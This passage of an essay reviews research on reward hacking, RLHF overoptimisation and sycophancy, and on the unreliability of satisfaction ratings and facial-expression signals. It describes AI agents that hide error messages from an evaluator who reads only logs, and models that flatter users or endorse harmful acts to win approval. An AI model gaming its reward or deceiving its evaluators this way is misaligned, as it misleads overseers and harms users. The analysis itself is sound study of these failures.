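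The loss stops there because the omitted attributes fall only to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. It assumes that more of any attribute is better but uses up resources, that the robot eventually raises its score as high as possible, and that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The last assumption holds if the attributes contribute separately to benefit and resource use, each has diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses, and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Under these assumptions, optimising any fixed score that omits an attribute eventually pushes the total benefit below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall low enough.

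At the Städel Museum, accuracy had almost no bearing on ratings, so it is a plausible candidate for an attribute the score omits. However, the theorem does not establish how soon the decline would begin, and its assumption of complete optimisation does not hold if a developer stops training early.

### Scores that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask for the stronger guarantee that raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

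In one illustration, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one of the eight possible sets of rooms above another that the owner values more.

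The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. For example, suppose one policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, for a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Another cleans the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time and does nothing otherwise, so its true and proxy rewards are both 1.2 on average. The second policy has the higher proxy reward, but its true reward is 0.8 lower.

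Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable, meaning that a change of policy that raises one never lowers the other, only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result applies to the set of all policies, including random ones. It holds however the environment behaves, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and the reward depends only on these.

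The reason is easiest to see with policies that choose randomly at the outset between the best and the worst behaviour. With the right odds, such a policy can match the value of any other policy. If the proxy and the true reward need different odds to match a given policy, odds halfway between the two give a policy that one function ranks above the given policy and the other ranks below it. The functions avoid this disagreement only if they need the same odds for every policy, in which case they rank all policies identically. Considering only near-optimal policies does not prevent the disagreement.

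A useful unhackable proxy always exists when the set of policies is finite. A museum choosing among twenty finished chatbots is therefore in a better position than a developer who can adjust a chatbot's probabilities continuously. But the theorem gives the museum no reason to think that star ratings are such a proxy.

The definition is very strict, since one reversal counts even if it is tiny or no training run would ever reach it. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more lenient definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The worked example with U = S − 0.5F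 is hackable under the strict definition, because trading one unit of substance for two of flattery raises the rating and lowers the benefit. It is not hackable under the lenient definition, although it would be if U were S − 0.5F².

### Rare answers with enormous errors

RLHF usually penalises the new model for drifting from the original, and the penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. This divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give an answer than the original, averaged over the new model's answers. It is measured in nats and is 0 when the models are identical. The penalty is meant to keep the new model near answers that the reward model scores accurately.

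Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty can fail completely. They write the score as true benefit plus error, and the result depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

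If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, so that scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new model that gives such answers once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the old one, gains at least 1,000 points of average score. Its divergence is only about 0.03 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better-rated of two answers. Users are no better off if those high scores come from error.

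If benefit and error are independent and light-tailed, and benefit has no upper limit, expected benefit instead grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. Optimal training multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its score. Because the score is the sum of benefit and error, this function is the product of one factor for benefit and one for error. Training therefore raises both, and the increase in error does not reduce the increase in benefit.

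*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar division by modelling the measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. Normally distributed discrepancies produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

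Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see which case applies. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it does not rule out heavy tails. Developers can prevent this particular failure by capping the score, as a five-star scale does.

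The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend. Suppose ratings are exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones, and the noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. The very highest ratings will still go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive noise. Optimisation fails for a similar reason in the worked example with U = S − 0.5F². The error, F + 0.5F², is light-tailed, but the most flattering answers have the largest errors and are bad for the user.

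### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who rate an answer often cannot see everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what they observed, and tends to choose whichever of two cases seems better, more reliably when the apparent difference in value is larger. Enough such comparisons determine which policy is best if the evaluator sees everything, but if they see only part, standard RLHF optimises how good events look to them.

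A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the evaluator's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. Suppose policy A has the highest apparent value of any policy, but policy B has the highest true value, and neither policy is best on both measures. The evaluator must then overestimate A more than B, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to make its good work visible. They prove that at least one must occur in this situation, provided the same events always produce the same observations.

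They illustrate both failures with a software agent whose evaluator reads only a log file. In one task, the agent can install a graphics package in a way that hides error messages. If the evaluator is too trusting of a log without errors, training favours hiding them. In another task, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of a missing message, training favours producing a long log, even though the evaluator would rather not read it. A museum guide could go wrong in the same two ways, by leaving out its doubts or by spending too much of the tour on its sources. "Deceptive" here means systematically producing false beliefs, and the theorem does not assume any intent to deceive.

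Lang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to know what the evaluator believes. In four small tests, a method adapted to use this knowledge found the best policy three times, once by luck, while standard RLHF never did. Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. No amount of feedback can then determine a separate value for each case. The model also optimistically assumes that people compare options more consistently than they really do.

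### From biased comparisons to sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply this kind of analysis to a chatbot whose user has revealed a false belief. Each answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. They assume that the reward r is fixed and that training finds the exact optimum for a given KL penalty. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here β is the strength of optimisation, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

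Their Theorem 1 gives the change in the rate of agreement as

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, Cov is the covariance under the original model, and Z is the average of e^(βr). Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have the larger average weight. Suppose the original model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1 while every correction earns 0.5. With β = 1, training raises agreement to 41%, and with β = 4 to 76%. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with changes much less at low β, because there is little agreement to amplify.

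Theorem 2 concerns weak optimisation, where average rewards determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive when averaged across the prompts, any sufficiently small amount of optimisation increases sycophancy. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the averages and reverse the effect.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the people who compare answers, but a simple majority for agreement is not enough to create it. Suppose 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The reward model works with log-odds, so the one strong preference for correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for agreement, and the learned reward favours correction on average. In a test with public reward models, agreeing answers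 had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of agreeing answers' average weight to correcting answers' average weight, or zero if correcting answers already have the larger weight. In the numerical example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreement and returns the rate of agreement to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the original model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy that ordinary training produces.

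The correction leaves the original 30% in place. It also needs a detector that recognises both false beliefs and agreement with them. Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit the detector's mistakes, and they have not yet measured how well the correction preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

### Measured curves

Using human judges to measure how quality changes during RLHF is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then declined.

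They expressed the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

- for best-of-n selection, d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly that gain wears off. (The sycophancy model uses β for something else, the strength of optimisation.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the worked example, when training reweights answers exponentially by rating, average substance and average flattery both rise by d. With U = S − 0.5F², the change in expected benefit is d(1 − 0.5d), which is the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.5.

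Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions in a new experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute α to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and most of the later decline to the extremal variant.

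The KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much like early stopping, though the researchers suspected that this result depends on their settings. Their experiment also measures only the gap between a proxy and the gold model's labels, and leaves out the gap between people's labels and what is good for them, which matters a great deal for satisfaction ratings.

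Outside such an experiment, there is no gold score. Lambert describes a check by the AI company Anthropic, which split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised against one and scored the results with both. A growing gap between the scores reveals quirks of a single reward model, but the check cannot detect a preference for flattery that is present in both halves of the data.

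Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, shows a similar decline at high divergence, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The square root of the logarithm of that number fitted the results well across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this value by only about 40%.

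### When optimising a score is safe

Lambert's lecture states the law as a certainty: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." The worked example with U = S − 0.5F is a counterexample, because the benefit keeps rising however many answers the developers choose from, though it rises less than the rating does.

If the benefit eventually falls, developers can stop optimising before it does. With U = S − 0.5F², choosing from 8 answers is better than choosing from either 1 or 1,000. But the ratings don't show where the benefit peaks, so developers need another measure of benefit, at least on a sample of answers. A limit on KL divergence restrains the optimisation but doesn't show where to set that limit.

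Another option is to hold constant every attribute the score omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot does this, and the score correctly measures the value of the remaining attributes, each gain in score is an equal gain in benefit. This is difficult when nobody has a complete list of the attributes. They also prove that people can get steady improvement by regularly changing the score to cover the attributes that currently matter most, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

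Gao and colleagues estimate that if developers collect fresh judgements and train a new reward model in each of k rounds of RLHF, the final gold score rises by βd log k. They assume, without testing it, that α and β stay the same from round to round. New rounds would not reduce the regressional part of the error, and judges who like flattery will keep rewarding it.

Changing what the score rewards can therefore matter more than limiting how hard developers optimise it. Suppose the rating is R = S + wF, where w is the weight raters give flattery, and the benefit is again U = S − cF. The expected benefit of an answer with rating R is then R(1 − cw)/(1 + w²), so choosing higher-rated answers raises the expected benefit when cw is less than 1 and lowers it when cw is more than 1. With c = 1.5, selection only did harm when raters valued both qualities equally, but it helps if they give flattery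 less than two thirds of the weight they give substance.

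## What satisfaction ratings measure

In practice, users don't rate most answers, unlike in the last section's worked examples, where every answer had a rating. A satisfaction score therefore measures only what the people who chose to respond thought at the moment they responded.

### Who gives ratings

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, write that only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They took the figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gives no data for it but in the same sentence cites a 2024 guide from Nebuly, a company that sells tools for analysing user feedback. AI Accelerator Institute's notice for a Nebuly talk in February 2025, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly*, put the share at less than 1%. The 1–3% figure appears to be a vendor's estimate that researchers have repeated.

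Some studies have counted how often users give ratings, but they count different things. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. A sample of 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling some 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). The share of developers who gave ratings could be much larger, because those conversations may have come from as many as 120 of the 372 developers. Members of the public who tried *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a chatbot from Meta, rated about 7% of its turns.

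Nam and colleagues think developers have no reason to interrupt their work to give feedback. Other users don't know they can give it. In a survey for *Constraining Participation* (2024), not knowing about the feedback option made up 34.6% of the reasons people gave for never using it.

A low response rate skews an average only if the people who respond differ from those who don't, but they often do. Microsoft's *Request explicit feedback on selected system outputs* warns designers that users with moderate views may not respond. Suppose 1,000 people use a museum's chatbot, and their opinions of it average 3 stars. The museum first shows everyone a small rating button. Later it asks for a rating mainly when a visitor has just typed "thank you".

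| Honest opinion | Visitors | Ratings from the button | Ratings from the later prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 200 | 10 (5% respond) | 20 (10% respond) |
| 3 stars | 600 | 6 (1% respond) | 6 (1% respond) |
| 1 star | 200 | 20 (10% respond) | 4 (2% respond) |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

The score rises by 1.6 stars although no visitor is any happier. In general, the error in the average equals the covariance between people's opinions and their chance of responding, divided by the overall response rate. For the button, that is −0.02/0.036, or about −0.56 stars. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would not change the error.

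The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2008) estimated that eBay traders were more likely to leave feedback when satisfied than when dissatisfied. People typing to a chatbot express dissatisfaction more often than satisfaction. At Google, about 7% of turns contained negative sentiment and 1% positive, and in the chatbot logs that Wang and colleagues used, a model labelled 12% of conversations as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. Yet BlenderBot's users clicked "like" about as often as "dislike". None of these figures shows what users who expressed no opinion thought.

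Chang and colleagues tried to infer preferences without ratings by recording mouse movements and, through webcams, where people looked. In 64% of cases, a model using these signals correctly predicted which of two answers a crowdworker would prefer, compared with 55% from the text alone. Such a method could cover people who never click on a rating. But it learns to predict stated preferences, including any mistakes in them, and the researchers had deliberately chosen topics that the workers would not know well.

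### Timing, inflation and scales

Most chatbots ask for a rating within seconds of the answer. Some users can check the answer in that time. One Google developer thanked the assistant because its suggestion had fixed a build error, which is strong evidence that the suggestion was good. Someone who asks about a tax rule may not find out whether the answer was right until a year later, if at all.

Suppose 100 people rate an AI's tax advice right after receiving it, and the average is 4.5 stars. Twenty of the answers contain an error, and 15 of the 20 people who received them discover it within a month and would now give 1 star. If their first ratings were typical, the average drops to about 4.0. The other five are still satisfied because they haven't found the error. Delayed ratings therefore reflect more of the errors, but not all of them, and fewer people will answer a survey about a conversation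 they had a month ago.

Ratings also drift upwards. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market where employers' public ratings of workers rose for years, and they traced much of the rise to raters' reluctance to harm the workers. That pressure is probably weaker for chatbots, since a bad rating doesn't threaten the chatbot's livelihood. Politeness towards the person asking is more relevant. In *"Yours is better!"*, Dell and colleagues (2012) found that people in India were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a device they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the alternative was identical. A museum would likely see a similar bias if it sent a friendly researcher to ask visitors about its new robot.

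Averaging ratings can also hide failures. A chatbot that gets 4 stars from everyone and one that gets 5 stars from three quarters of its users and 1 star from the rest both average 4, but the second has failed one user in four. Averaging also counts the step from 1 to 2 stars as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Longer questionnaires reduce random error because a slip on one item matters less, but five questions about pleasantness only measure pleasantness more precisely.

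Two kinds of explicit feedback can disagree. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) examined conversations from the 2017 Alexa Prize, a contest in which owners of Amazon's Echo speakers talked to competing chatbots. Some clearly bad conversations got good ratings, and ratings did not correlate with the praise and complaints that users voiced while talking. Longer conversations contained more praise, perhaps only because they had more room for it. At Google, conversations averaged about 10 turns when the sentiment was negative and 4 when it was neutral. A developer who replaced ratings with conversation length would have to know whether longer conversations with their product tend to be happy or unhappy.

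### People who get flattering advice

The best evidence on what people reward when they rate advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2026 *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often language models take the user's side by giving three sets of messages to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and others of that generation, which newer models have since replaced. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

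The first set contained 3,027 general requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The second set contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these posts, which the researchers had picked because the community had decided against the poster. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as deceiving an employer or forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47%.

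These rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor opposed the action, and the median model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the harmful statements. A typical model therefore explicitly endorsed about one in ten of all the harmful statements. Cheng and colleagues consider their count cautious, because people often take a neutral reply as approval. The headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, seems to be a gap in percentage points. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the researchers selected posts where the verdict went against the poster, which makes the human rate zero. An individual friend or stranger would sometimes have sided with the poster despite that verdict.

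*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes an exchange of letters in *Science*. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated online comments may not resemble real social life, in which people also flatter one another. Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that users often see AI as a neutral outsider, so they had compared the models with people who had no stake in the quarrel. The result also held when they used crowdworkers' judgements. It is still unknown whether the gap would be larger or smaller if the models were compared with friends giving advice.

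They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which the Reddit community had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether it was labelled as written by a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a live chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

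| Outcome | Warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | Reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
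| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic replies higher and trusted their source more. They also became surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Neither a warm tone nor a label saying whether a human or an AI wrote the reply changed participants' judgements of the conflict, although people gave better ratings to replies they thought a human had written. Telling users that their adviser is a machine may therefore lower its ratings without protecting them from its influence.

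In the terms of the earlier worked example, this is direct evidence that raters give flattery a positive weight. The size of that weight is less certain, because every reply in the experiments either endorsed the user's behaviour or criticised it. Part of the gap may come from people marking down criticism rather than marking up praise. The gap is also modest. In the live chat, 0.46 points was an increase of about 9%, so even the critical chatbot scored about 5 out of 7 for quality.

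The harm is harder to establish in the live chat than in the imagined quarrels, because nobody heard the other side. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. Participants also reported their intentions after one conversation, and these may not match what they later did. Still, even a perfectly honest rating from the user would leave out the friend or relative on the other side of the quarrel, who was affected by the advice but could not rate it.

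### Whether users notice

Stanford (2026) reports signs that participants in the study could not tell when the AI was being overly agreeable. One likely reason is that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When someone asked about pretending to be unemployed for two years in front of a girlfriend, a model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest, and those who saw their chatbot as more objective were more strongly affected.

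Other people do notice sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025, some months after OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update. Some users recognised stock praise at the start of every answer. Others tested the chatbot by submitting bad business ideas to see whether it would object, rephrasing a question to see whether its opinion changed, or giving the same question to a competing model. These methods take prior knowledge or extra work, and users who click thumbs-up straight after an answer usually lack that knowledge and haven't done that work.

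Finding out late can hurt users. One person wrote that ChatGPT's praise had convinced them their project would succeed, and that they lost all motivation once they learned how readily it praised everyone. They would have been sincere in any rating they gave during the months when they believed the praise.

About 9.5% of the forum discussion expressed serious concern, and about 10% was positive, much of it from people who valued the support while coping with trauma, isolation or mental illness. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their percentages are rough because they come from matching words against lists, and some of what users praised may have been ordinary kindness rather than sycophancy. The forum also can't show how many users notice flattery, because people who never noticed it had no reason to post about it.

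Batzner and colleagues complained in December 2025 that researchers who claim a model is sycophantic rarely test how people perceive sycophancy. Only one of the studies they reviewed used human evaluators, who judged the model's general performance. They suggest that researchers who have not asked people should use narrower terms such as "agreeableness bias". Cheng and colleagues did ask people about quality, trust and objectivity, which answers part of the complaint. But if users mistake flattery for objectivity, their perceptions cannot settle whether an answer was sycophantic. Researchers need people's perceptions to learn how flattery affects ratings, but they also need an outside standard to judge whether the flattery was deserved.

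### Patients and students

Hospitals and universities have relied on satisfaction scores for far longer than chatbot developers have, and researchers there have compared the scores with outcomes.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) studied about 52,000 American adults and tracked deaths among most of them for an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter, and their death rate was 26% higher after adjustment for differences in health and background. One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need. Another is that seriously ill people see their doctors more and come to appreciate them, and the adjustment didn't fully account for this.

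Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) re-examined the same national survey and found the link for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but no significant link for deaths that it could have. This fits the second explanation better. More than half of the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year, so a single score is a poor summary of years of care. A review of 55 studies by Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective treatment. The claim that higher satisfaction causes deaths is therefore weak, but the evidence gives little support for using satisfaction as a substitute for health outcomes.

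The evidence on teaching casts more doubt on ratings. Many universities run several sections of a course with different teachers and a common exam, which lets researchers check whether students learn more from the teachers they rate highly. An influential 1981 analysis by Peter Cohen put the correlation between ratings and learning at 0.43. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) showed that this figure came largely from small studies, which are more likely to be published when their results are striking. Large studies found little or no correlation, and the paper's own updated analysis found no significant correlation.

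Exams are an imperfect standard too. Sections of one course share a syllabus, which narrows the differences between teachers, and a final exam can reward short-term cramming. Carrell and West (2010) followed students into later courses at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did well in the current course got better evaluations, but those students tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses. The ratings tracked a real result, but one that was a poor measure of lasting learning.

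### The case for ratings

Users know things that nobody else does, including what they wanted. When someone on Reddit criticised a divorcing woman for relying on ChatGPT's unchallenging support, another user replied that outsiders didn't know her state of mind or what she had asked for. If developers stop listening to users, they will have to rely on somebody else's idea of a good answer, and that person may also be wrong and has less at stake.

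Ratings also reflect plain failures. BlenderBot's users could say why they disliked a reply, and their most common complaints were that it was off topic or nonsensical. Crowdworkers who reviewed the conversations agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose early messages were more negative were slightly less likely to be using the assistant a month later. The correlation was only 0.15, but it suggests that the complaints reflected something that mattered to the developers.

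A satisfaction rating is most reliable when the user can check the answer before rating it and is the only person who bears the consequences. A programmer who asks for help with their own program can meet both conditions by running it before giving a rating. Someone who asks whether they treated their sister badly can't check the answer in this way, and the answer may also affect their sister. The same five-star scale can therefore be a good measure in one conversation and a poor one in another, and averaging the ratings hides this difference.

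### Well-being as a target

In *Position*, a 2026 paper at a major machine-learning conference, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues propose changing the target for conversations of the second kind. They want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Developers would measure delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it.

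The proposal addresses several of the faults described above. Measuring later allows time for errors to show up. By choosing a coach, users can tell the system they want criticism, which they cannot do with a thumbs-up. Anderson and colleagues also want limits on harm to other people, so harm to the sister would count.

Well-being is closer than satisfaction to what a good adviser should serve, but developers can't train a model on it directly. They would need a questionnaire or some other measure, which would be another proxy. A chatbot could lower its users' regret scores, for example, by helping them decide better or by talking them out of their doubts. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies made people surer that they had been right, and people who are sure they were right have little to regret. Measures of progress towards goals have a similar weakness, because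 people progress faster towards easier goals. Bill Hibbard's imagined machine, which made people easier to satisfy, would do well on both measures.

Delay also makes a reply's effect harder to detect. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, because so much else has happened by the time the outcome arrives that nobody can tell which reply contributed to it. By a standard rule of thumb, a researcher needs about 16/d² people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. If a change to a chatbot improves well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, each group needs about 400 people, but an improvement of 0.02, which seems more realistic for occasional advice, requires about 40,000.

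A company with millions of users could run a trial of that size to compare two versions of a chatbot. It would need to assign the versions at random, because people who choose a coach probably differ from people who choose a concierge, and follow up with users who had lost interest. The trial would not produce a usable score for each chatbot reply, which training requires. To get one, developers would be tempted to train a model to predict later well-being from the conversation. Like thumbs-up ratings, its predictions would be available within seconds, and a chatbot could be optimised to raise them. Delayed well-being is more useful as an occasional check on a system trained by other means, provided developers don't run the check on hundreds of versions and keep the one that scores best.

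## What facial expressions reveal about how someone feels

Most users never rate an AI system, but a camera can record the face of anyone in front of it, so some developers hope to infer satisfaction from smiles and frowns. Psychologists have long disagreed about how closely facial expressions match feelings. They have found that happy people smile more often than expected by chance, but that a single smile is weak evidence of how someone feels.

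### From muscle movements to emotion labels

A facial action unit is a coded movement of particular facial muscles. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the standard list, the Facial Action Coding System, in 1978. Unit 12 pulls up the lip corners, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 4 lowers the brows. Human coders train for many weeks before they can reliably mark which units appear in a video. The codes describe only the movement, so units 6 and 12 together indicate only raised cheeks and lip corners, whatever the person feels.

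Expression software may report these units or convert them into emotion labels. Microsoft's Emotion API, for example, gave a confidence score for each of several states, including anger, contempt, happiness, surprise and "neutral". A happiness score of 0.9 usually means only that the face resembles pictures that people had labelled "happy", not that there is a 90% chance the person is happy.

Software can make mistakes in detecting a facial movement or in inferring a feeling from it. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence, reports that software agreed with expert coders about facial movements more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest on less controlled pictures, accuracy fell below 83%. Even that figure overstates the software's ability, because most movements are absent from most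 pictures, so a program that never reported a wink would be right about nearly every face. A stricter measure called F1, which ignores correct reports that a movement is absent, was below 0.65 out of 1.

Better cameras and models can keep improving the detection of facial movements, but inferring a feeling from those movements is still unsound if people with the same feeling move their faces differently.

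### Signs of emotion or tools of influence

According to the basic emotion view, certain emotions evolved together with their own facial signals. Ekman's best-known evidence came from Papua New Guinea, where he asked members of a preliterate group to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised those posed by Americans.

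Supporters of this view accept that happy people don't always smile. They expect some variation around a typical pattern and attribute larger departures to other causes, such as display rules, which are learned customs about when to show or hide a feeling. More recent defenders, including Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, have extended the list from six emotions to more than 20, including awe, pride and embarrassment. They also count head movements, body movements and sounds as expressions of emotion.

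In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (2018), Crivelli and Fridlund argue for a behavioural ecology view, in which people use their faces to change what others do rather than to show inner states. Fridlund originally believed in basic emotions, as he recalls in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* (2015). He now interprets the crying face as a request for comfort, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Strategic Expression*. The earliest evidence came from a bowling alley, where bowlers smiled when they turned to face their companions rather than when they made a strike, as Young describes in *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays* (2018).

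People may treat a computer as an audience for their facial expressions even when nobody else is there. Fridlund says, in a university release carried by Medical Xpress (2018), that people make faces at drinks machines that keep their change and at computers that restart during a presentation. Counting machines as an audience makes it harder to test the theory that people make faces to influence an audience, because few faces could then count against it. But the observation matters for AI. A museum visitor may smile at a robot to encourage it, to be polite or to end the conversation. Such a smile could help the robot decide what to do next and still be a poor measure of satisfaction.

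The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Barrett and Ekman each correctly reject a view that the other doesn't really hold. Either way, a developer only needs to know how often smiles and good feelings occur together, not why people smile.

### How often the expected face appears

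Reliability is how often people in a given emotional state make the expected face, and specificity is how rarely they make that face in other states. By a common convention, rates of 70% or more are strong evidence for the basic emotion view, 40–69% moderate and 20–39% weak.

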